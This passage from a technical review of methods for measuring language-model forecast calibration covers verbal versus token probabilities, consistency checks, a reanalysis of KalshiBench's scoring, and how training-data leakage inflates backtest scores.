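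Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared token probabilities with written ones from the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off. They asked the model whether a label applied to a text (for example, that one sentence follows from another) and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. Over 480 pairs, the sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for written ones.

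The token probabilities were also too low in total, while the written probabilities were too high. The token probabilities favoured "no" both times in 196 of the 480 pairs, and the written probabilities favoured "yes" both times in 47. The test covered only one model and did not use forecasting questions, but a tester who had used only one method would have mistaken that method's bias for a property of the model.

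### Counting answers over repeated samples

Most models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can ask the question 100 times and take the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the many samples needed for a precise estimate make it expensive. If the true share is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way with ten samples and still 9 with 100.

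For questions of fact, counting how often a model repeats an answer is a reasonable guide to its confidence, because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess differently each time. For forecasts, the count can be badly misleading. A model that gives a prime minister a 70% chance of staying in office through the year should answer "yes" every time it is asked for its best guess. The count is then 100%, because it measures how stable the answer is.

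Sampling a model repeatedly is more useful when each sample is itself a probability. Averaging five or ten written forecasts removes some of the random variation between them, but not an error they all share.

### The signal inside the model and the number it states

Written confidence might be poor because the model has no information about how reliable its answer is, or because it has some but doesn't express it. Work from 2026 on small open models supports the second explanation.

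Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia. They asked each question 50 times and recorded how often the model was right. They then fitted a linear formula to predict that success rate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing a reply. In one model, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate across groups of questions. So the activations contained a usable estimate of accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

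A formula fitted to predict the model's written confidence from its activations used a pattern almost unrelated to the one that predicted accuracy. Miao and Ungar found that the cosine similarity between the two patterns, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04. This suggests that the model doesn't simply read its written number off its internal estimate of accuracy. Stated confidence and accuracy could still be related from question to question, since two formulas can weight the activations differently and give similar outputs.

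The relationship also depended on whether the model solved the problem in the same reply as it rated its chances. When it gave only a rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it did both, they opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Forecasting prompts nearly always ask for reasoning and a probability together. The effect may not carry over from small models answering trivia to large ones forecasting elections, but it is easy to test by asking for the probability in a separate request and comparing the scores.

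Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Before training, their model put most of the probability on high digits when it wrote its confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong, even though its activations held a weak signal of whether the answer was right. A later section describes how training can strengthen the link between that signal and the stated confidence.

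### Favourite values

Written probabilities also cluster on a few values. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B used only eight different values across 960 written answers, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones.

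Because of this bunching, the numbers vary too little with difficulty. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained one of the models with a reward for good calibration, then tested it on an easier and a harder set of problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same model can therefore look well calibrated on questions of one difficulty and badly overconfident on harder ones.

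Bunched forecasts also limit discrimination. If a model writes 95% for events whose real chances range from 80% to 99%, its users can't tell which events are more likely, and no formula applied to the 95% can separate them afterwards. A histogram of the forecasts shows the bunching.

### KalshiBench and two meanings of "confidence"

A few words in a prompt can matter more than the method used to get a probability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff Nel lists for the five models he tested. He reported an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.284 and 0.298 for three other models, and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. He concluded that all five were overconfident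 and that more reasoning makes calibration worse.

Nel asked each model to answer yes or no, and then to give "a number from 0 to 100 representing your confidence that the answer is 'yes'", which is the probability of the event. But the number came straight after the model's own answer, under the label "confidence", and the prompt ended with an instruction that the model should be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. That instruction describes confidence in the chosen answer, the other quantity distinguished in the first section. A model that thinks an event has a 5% chance should answer "no" and write 5, but if it takes the number to mean confidence in "no", it writes 95. Nel's scoring then treats this as a 95% forecast, and if the event does not happen, the model gets a Brier penalty of 0.90 instead of 0.0025.

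The published tables suggest that GPT-5.2 did this almost every time. It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, and at least 230 of those answers came with a number of 50 or more, because only one of its numbers was below 50. If those numbers were probabilities of the event, GPT-5.2 was forecasting that nearly all the events were likely to happen. Those forecasts would have been right about 40% of the time, because only 121 of the 300 events happened, whereas its actual answers were right 65.3% of the time.

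The calibration table shows how the error got into the score. Its "accuracy" column gives the share of events that happened in each bin. If we multiply each of GPT-5.2's figures in that column by the number of forecasts in its bin and add up the results, we get 121, the number of events that happened, and not 196, the number of right answers. The calculation therefore, in effect, compared the model's confidence in its answers with the base rate of the questions. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 79.8% and 40.3% of the events happened, a difference of 39.5 points, which matches the reported ECE of 0.395.

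Two of Nel's figures also conflict. His calibration table gives an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2's forecasts between 90% and 100%, which implies that 66.3% were wrong. Another table, based on a direct count of wrong answers, gives an error rate of 27.7% above 90% confidence. Both can be correct only if at least about 39% of these forecasts (66.3% minus 27.7%) were confident "no" answers that turned out right.

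It is fairer to compare average confidence with the share of right answers. Nel's averages treat a number below 50 as confidence in "no", so 3 counts as 97. The averages are therefore valid whichever way a model interpreted the question.

| Model | "No" answers | "No" answers with a number of 50 or more | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap (points) | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
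| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | at least 14 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | about 160 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | about 140 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | at least 230 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | about 110 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

GPT-5.2's gap is about 15 points, not 40. An ECE calculated from the same confidences would be at least as large as the gap, and probably somewhat larger, but calculating it would require the individual forecasts.

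The tables also allow a rough estimate of the Brier scores, if we take every number as confidence in the answer given. GPT-5.2's score falls from the published 0.433 to about 0.25, and all five models score between 0.22 and 0.26. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.24. Nel reported that four of the five models did worse than the base rate, most of them by a wide margin, but on this reading all five are close to it, and 300 questions are too few to separate them.

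The finding of overconfidence still holds. Every model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and when the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 14.7% and 32.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE of 0.120 is also roughly right, because Claude used the whole scale as the prompt intended, with at least 16 forecasts in each of the ten bins. It was overconfident at both ends, since seven of the 36 events it gave less than 10% happened, and six of the 20 it gave more than 90% did not. Some of the 0.120 is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.06 on 300 questions.

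Only Claude's first place in the ranking is still supported. GPT-5.2 is no longer clearly the worst, and sampling error alone could shift each gap by about 5 points either way. The claim about reasoning also loses its main support. The three largest gaps belong to models that reason at length, but the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, and Nel did not run GPT-5.2 with less reasoning for comparison.

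All of this is inferred from published tables. Confirming how each model interpreted the question would require seeing its replies, and some models probably mixed the two meanings. The latest archived copy of the paper's version history, from 31 January 2026, lists only the original version of 17 December 2025, and no published reply has been found.

### Checks to run before scoring

A tester could have caught this problem in a few minutes by comparing each answer with its number. If the tester asks for the probability of "yes", a "no" with a number above 50 is a contradiction. A handful of these may be slips, but if they make up most of the "no" answers, the model's numbers represent something other than the probability of "yes". It is safer to ask only for the probability that the event happens, without using the word "confidence", and derive the yes or no from the number.

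The next check is to ask the opposite question in a separate conversation and add the two probabilities, which should total about 100%. A model that reports confidence in its answer instead of the probability of the event may write 95 for "Will the treaty pass?" when its answer is no, and 95 for "Will the treaty fail to pass?" when its answer is yes, for a total of 190%.

Smaller discrepancies are normal. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate requests create separate contexts, so the laws of probability alone don't require the replies to be consistent. The tester also has to reverse the question completely. If the prompt mentions an earlier estimate of 30%, the reversed prompt must give 70%, and the factual evidence must stay word for word the same.

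When a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to moderately more or less than 100%, averaging can help. Suppose the model's probability for the event would be p, but it adds the same amount b to every "yes". It then gives p + b for the event and 1 − p + b for the opposite. Subtracting the latter from 1 gives p − b, and the average of p + b and p − b is p. So a model that gives 70% to an event and 45% to its opposite would get (70 + 55) / 2 = 62.5%. This removes the bias towards "yes" but doesn't correct any error in p itself.

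The tester should also repeat some questions word for word, to measure how much of any discrepancy is random. Li and colleagues did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The sums of its paired probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, while random variation between repeats would have produced a difference of only 0.013. Most of the error was therefore systematic.

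Comparisons between models or dates should keep the wording around the question fixed, because *OptimismBench* (2026) found that adding one sentence of good or bad news moved estimates by 7 to 15 points.

### Consistency across related questions

The negation check is one of ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). These checks can be run without knowing the outcomes, so they work on questions that won't be settled for years. For example, a forecaster should give the same probability to two wordings of one question, and should never give an event a lower probability than something that implies it. Conditional probabilities must also multiply correctly. If a party has a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and raises taxes must be 30%.

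To measure how badly a forecaster fails, Paleka and colleagues treat its probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning from them, whatever happens. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit in their market is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q sum to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also ten points away from 1, it is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where ten points make more difference. The KalshiBench mistake, with 0.95 on both sides, would score 1.66.

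OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions written from news articles. It did about as badly when the question was only reworded. Newer models can do far better on negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 1. Models still have trouble with other checks. *OptimismBench* gave five models from the Claude, Gemini and Mistral families progressively stronger evidence in one direction, and the probability moved the wrong way at some point in 27% to 47% of cases.

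Consistent forecasters also tend to have better Brier scores, but the strength of the correlation depends on the consistency check. For the rule about multiplying conditional probabilities, Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on news questions the models that passed more often were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

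Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern with newer models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. They asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A trader could also make 20 cents per dollar from a model whose probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1.4. The models ranked in nearly the same order by Brier score, but those scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B more consistent, and adding a relevant news headline made it less so.

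None of these checks can show that a model is calibrated. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one wrong outcome is perfectly consistent, and one who says 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks. Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it several related questions and adjusting its forecasts until they agreed with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

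## Choosing questions whose answers the model cannot know

Unlike consistency checks, measuring calibration requires known outcomes. The quickest way to get them is to ask about past events, but the model may have read about those events. Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be forecasting it.

Leakage makes a model look accurate, and it can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence each, but is right only 70% of the time when it has to forecast. If it learned the outcomes of half the questions in training, it gets those 50 right and 35 of the other 50, for a total of 85. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.13. On questions about next month's events, the gap would still be 20 points.

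Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leaked information as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. This leaves 1 − w times the original error, so the Brier penalty, which is the squared error, falls by a fraction w(2 − w). If a model without the leak would give 40% to an event that happened, its penalty is 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to 100% makes it 70% and cuts the penalty by three quarters, to 0.09.

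### Live questions and backtests

In a live test, the tester asks the model about future events, stores its forecasts and waits for the outcomes. The answers can't leak because they don't exist when the model makes its forecasts. But the wait can last months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The benchmarks ForecastBench and FutureX work this way and keep adding new questions.

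A backtest uses questions that are already settled and asks the model to answer as of an earlier date. The tester gets a score the same day, and can then change a prompt and try again. But backtests go out of date because each new model is trained on more recent news. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the documentation for FutureX's archive of past questions warns that newer models may already know the outcomes.

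| Type of test | Time to a score | Main cost | How outcomes can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Weeks to years | Waiting | Hardly at all |
| Backtest after the cutoff, no search | Same day | Few questions are recent enough | Inexact cutoffs; choice of questions |
| Backtest after the cutoff, stored web pages | Same day | Collecting pages in advance | The same, plus misdated pages |
| Backtest after the cutoff, date-filtered search | Same day | Checking every page | The same, plus later text on old pages |
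| Backtest before the cutoff, with an instruction to forget | Same day | None, as questions are plentiful | The model's own memory |

Even a live test can mislead if the model has a search tool. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the model can find the current price on a prediction market and repeat it. This isn't leakage, because the price doesn't reveal the outcome, but the test then measures the market's calibration instead of the model's.

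### Cutoff dates are not exact

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model's knowledge becomes unreliable after that date, but they don't promise that the model has seen nothing later. The date may describe only the main body of training text, and the human ratings that developers collect afterwards may add newer facts.

Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) that put its cutoff at November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. System prompts can also leak facts directly. The one for Anthropic's chat service reportedly stated that Donald Trump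 had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Testers can estimate where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about events from different dates. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events. The same language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which a tested model's average grade dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model already knew less about events from the almost two years before it. GPT-OSS-120B's average dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, although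 OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable alternative, since Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

These measured dates indicate how fresh a model's knowledge is, but a tester needs the last date from which any outcome could have entered the training data. GPT-OSS-120B still correctly answered some questions about events after September 2023, so a backtest starting in October 2023 would include events covered in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and some of those refusals may hide knowledge that would still influence a forecast.

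A model's training cutoff can be no later than its release date if its weights don't change after release. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. They note that cutoffs are now so close to release that this can mean starting at the release date. KalshiBench, from the previous section, used questions from the latest stated cutoff onwards, with no gap.

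### Search results from the future

A margin doesn't help if the model can search the web. Many backtests restrict the search engine to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this restriction on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model check nearly 39,000 pages for information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

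One of the questions was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent, but a list of related stories beside it included a report of a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't solve the problem, since one page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event, as did a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war.

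El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which the search had exposed the answer, and gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily. The effect across a whole benchmark would be smaller, because search doesn't expose the answer to every question. The clean pages barely improved the score, so a tester who saw only the 0.108 would have wrongly credited the model with skill at using evidence.

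The search engine's ranking is harder to fix. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results concerned American politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Removing leaky pages by hand introduces another bias. A page may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its owner updated it, so deleting it removes misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have seen.

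Search can also leak later information about questions that a model can't have memorized. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three models 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after all three models' training cutoffs. They broke each model's explanation into separate claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted the claims by their effect on the forecast. Later information accounted for 17% to 19% of the total weight with date-filtered search, and less than 1% without search. An automatic checker that rejected claims dated too late and rebuilt the forecast from the rest reduced the share with search to between 3% and 4%.

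A safer option is to collect pages before the outcome exists and never change them. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket with a frozen copy of public Reddit posts. The model can read only posts written before the forecast date, and the paper reports its score beside that of the market price on the same day. The search over stored pages needs the same care. El Lahib and colleagues note that Bench to the Future, an earlier benchmark, stores its pages but ranks them with live Google search, so later events can affect which pages the model sees first.

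### Questions whose selection gives away the answer

Suppose a question set contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. A model that can identify the test as a backtest can infer the answer without any information about Sudan.

This example comes from a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

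This kind of selection distorts calibration even if the model never exploits it. If 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening by 2036, four might have happened after two years, with the other 96 questions still open. A backtest built from settled questions would include only those four. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have given each of them a 20% chance, but all four happened, so the forecaster would look badly underconfident. Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. This usually means waiting for the deadline, even if the event happens early.

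Writing questions from news reports after the events causes a similar problem, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. On one set of news-based questions, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions. News-based sets also tend to leave out companies that closed, since reporters stop writing about them. A forecaster could have asked in 2024 what such a company would earn in late 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero.

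### Telling a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow an instruction to ignore what they learned after a given date, which would let testers short of recent questions use old ones. Nine models were told to answer 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments as if they knew of nothing that happened after 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had settled before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and 276 settled after January 2025, the latest. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

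The models did much better on the older group of questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the groups overall, 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of elections and wars are harder to suppress because training data cover them so heavily.

Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap in Brier score (0.086) than the others (0.064), although their written reasoning showed fewer signs of leakage. In an audit, 98.8% of their explanations didn't mention anything after the pretended date. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor test for leakage. The claim-by-claim measure described above has the same weakness, because it can't detect knowledge that changes a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

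Metaculus users did about equally well on both groups of questions, which suggests that the later ones were not much harder. Their Brier scores were 0.232 and 0.243 for forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which it describes as the gap with the instruction. Its other figures suggest that 0.13 is the gap without the instruction and that the gap with it averaged about 0.07, still several times the human difference.

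The human comparison does not account for the time left until each question settled. As of January 2023, the older questions were at most about 15 months from settling, and the newer ones were at least two years away. Even a model that had truly forgotten everything would probably do worse on the newer ones.

Better evidence comes from questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek wasn't the stronger forecaster in general. Part of its advantage on the earlier questions may have come from background news instead of memorized outcomes, but the instruction failed in either case because it ruled out using both.

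### Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that a model can fail this check without any leakage. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions at the median date. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts. The models couldn't have memorized any of the outcomes, but they had more information about the world near their cutoffs, and that information grew stale with time.

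Asking more questions doesn't show how much leaked information improved a model's score. If a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without the leaked information could be anything from 0.12 to 1, because nobody has seen it answer them under that condition. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't narrow this range. Testers need a reference from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie offer two.

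An accurately known training cutoff helps separate leakage from fading general knowledge. General knowledge should fade gradually as events get later, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date points to leakage. It also helps to have a comparison model that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose general knowledge fades in the same way. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the comparison model's worsens from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. Fading knowledge and harder questions explain 0.03 of the tested model's increase, which leaves 0.05 for leakage. Adding that 0.05 to its score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score of 0.17.

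To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model further on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's omitted them. Training on each document once improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on it 64 times improved the score by 0.063. After 64 repetitions, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. But both methods rest on assumptions, and the jump at the planted cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average inflation per question. The leaked documents had also made the model more inclined to answer "no" in general, which worsened its forecasts on later questions. A jump is therefore more useful as a warning of leakage than as a correction to subtract from the score.

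Among commercial models, they found one such jump, in GPT-5.5. Its results worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made live at the time. This estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with different models gave 0.034, which could be chance. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

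A decline in accuracy after the cutoff doesn't prove leakage, and leakage can exist without one. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models showed no drop after their cutoffs and did about two points better on the later papers. But most results dropped when the researchers used fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers' abstracts. Rewording multiple-choice questions about news events also reduced the drop. GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4 went from a 1.0-point drop to a 2.8-point gain.

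They also used a model with public training data to show that exposure can be hard to detect. For 40 papers known to be in the data, a method that traces answers back to training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. These questions test fact and reasoning, and forecasting questions may behave differently. Rewording may also reduce the leakage itself, if the model no longer connects the question with what it has read. But a flat line could also mean that leakage before the cutoff and easier questions after it have cancelled out.

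### A test case: Resolved Market Forecasting

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a flat line of this kind. Its benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, has 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, half settled by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025. Four Claude models and two Qwen models saw only the text of each question, without search or market prices. On the later half, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216. No model did worse on the later half than on the earlier one, and the researchers conclude there is no sharp drop at the cutoff.

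They call the later half "post-cutoff" for all four Claude models, but the cutoffs they list don't support this. The table below combines their figures. Its last two columns show the base-rate score minus each model's Brier score for the same period, so higher is better.

| Model | Listed cutoff | Later questions that settled before the cutoff | Brier, to end of 2024 | Brier, from 30 June 2025 | Lead over base rate, earlier | Lead over base rate, later |
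|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | about 8 of 1,152 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 51 of 1,501 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 488 of 1,152 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | October 2023 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
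| Qwen2.5-7B | October 2023 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.031 | −0.018 |

Opus 4.1 is the only Claude model with a clean test, and its cutoff is the researchers' estimate. Sonnet 4.6 may have read the outcomes of 42% of its later questions, which is a serious problem. The problem is small for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, but neither has any safety margin. The counts seem to place each cutoff at the start of its month. If Sonnet 4.5's cutoff was at the end of July, the number of affected questions would be closer to 50. Some of the dates also need checking, because the paper lists Sonnet 4.6's release as December 2025, a month before its cutoff.

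The sample also can't show a sudden drop at Opus 4.1's March 2025 cutoff, because it contains no questions that settled between 1 January and 29 June of that year. Li, Li and Cong tried margins of up to 360 days and found Brier scores between 0.180 and 0.195 for the later questions with every margin, but changing the margin doesn't add questions from the missing months.

The earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable either. The base-rate score was 0.233 for the earlier period and about 0.216 for the later one, so a forecaster with no knowledge of individual events would have improved by 0.017. This accounts for more than half of Opus 4.1's improvement of 0.028. When each model is compared with the base rate for the same period, only Sonnet 4.5 has a larger lead on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the difference is within the margin of error.

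For Opus, the reliability component of the Brier score improved from 0.023 to 0.012 on the later questions, while resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The model was somewhat better calibrated on newer events but worse at telling likely ones from unlikely ones. This loss of discrimination could come from leakage in the earlier period or from the model's knowledge going stale. It doesn't show in the total score because better calibration and a more lopsided base rate offset it.

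The Qwen models allow a rough version of the comparison with a clean model. Some of the questions must predate Qwen's October 2023 cutoff, since the records start in 2021, although Li, Li and Cong treat both periods as falling after it. Qwen should still have memorized fewer of the outcomes than Claude. Qwen2.5-32B improved by 0.021 between the periods, and the Claude models improved by 0.010 to 0.031. Subtracting the Claude improvements from Qwen's gives an estimated inflation of −0.010 to 0.011 in the Claude models' earlier scores, with a margin of about 0.02 either way. These estimates show no sign of heavy leakage, but a modest amount would be too small to detect.

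This seems to contradict *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, in which models averaged about 0.11 on events from before their cutoffs. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Metaculus tournaments favour events that get a lot of coverage. More than three quarters of the later Polymarket questions are about sports or cryptocurrency or fall into a miscellaneous category, and only 7% are about politics or geopolitics. Without a date, a model may also fail to identify which of several similar events a question refers to.

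Li, Li and Cong see a slight sign of memorization in heavily traded markets, which were relatively easy for the Claude models in the earlier period and relatively hard in the later one. But Qwen2.5-32B, which they say could not have memorized either period, shows a larger shift than three of the four Claude models, so something other than memorization may be responsible.

The only result that remains valid is Opus 4.1's score of 0.183 on 1,502 questions, about 15% better than the base-rate score. Sonnet 4.6's training data covered far more of the period, yet it did no better, which is somewhat reassuring about the other Claude scores. Without market prices for the same questions, nobody can say how much better a good forecaster would have done.

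### A procedure for choosing questions

The earliest suitable outcome date for a question is the latest cutoff among the models compared plus a margin of a few months, or the latest release date if there is any doubt. If a developer gives only a month, evaluators can treat its last day as the cutoff. For the six models above, the latest cutoff is the end of January 2026, so a three-month margin would allow questions whose outcomes became public from May 2026 onwards. The outcome date is the day the result became public, because official settlement sometimes comes weeks later. Questions that also opened after the cutoff are better still, because the training data can't contain other people's forecasts of them.

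Evaluators should fix each question's wording, deadline and settlement rule before its outcome exists, and score every question once its deadline has passed, including those where nothing happened. They should also use more than one forecasting date, because a single test period can't distinguish skill from a gamble on one outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who assumes that one party will win the presidential election. Many questions about 2025 depend on the winner, so the forecaster will do either very well or very badly on all of them together.

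For each forecast, evaluators should record the exact model version, the system prompt, the time and the full reply. If the model searches, they should also save its queries and the text of every page as the model received it, because the page may change later. They should run the same questions without search too. If search produces a large gain on a few questions, they should start by reading the pages the model retrieved for those questions.

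Forecasts are worth keeping after their questions resolve. New models will soon be trained on data that includes the outcomes, but a forecast stored before the outcome was known can't have been influenced by it. Later testers can use such forecasts as a reference, as Zhang and Stadie did with ForecastBench's archive.

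## How well calibrated models are on open forecasting questions

Live tests avoid almost all the leakage described in the previous section. The largest are Prophet Arena, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval series. Prophet Arena's paper gives calibration errors for 23 models. The headline results of the other two are overall scores, which mix calibration with discrimination.

### Prophet Arena

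Every day Prophet Arena takes 20 new events from Kalshi, the prediction market that also supplied KalshiBench's questions. A search agent built on GPT-4o collects recent news about each event, and every model gets the same news and the current market prices. Each model then gives a probability for each yes-or-no question about the event, and forecasts again each time half the remaining time has passed. Since the models don't search for themselves, differences between them come from how they use the information.

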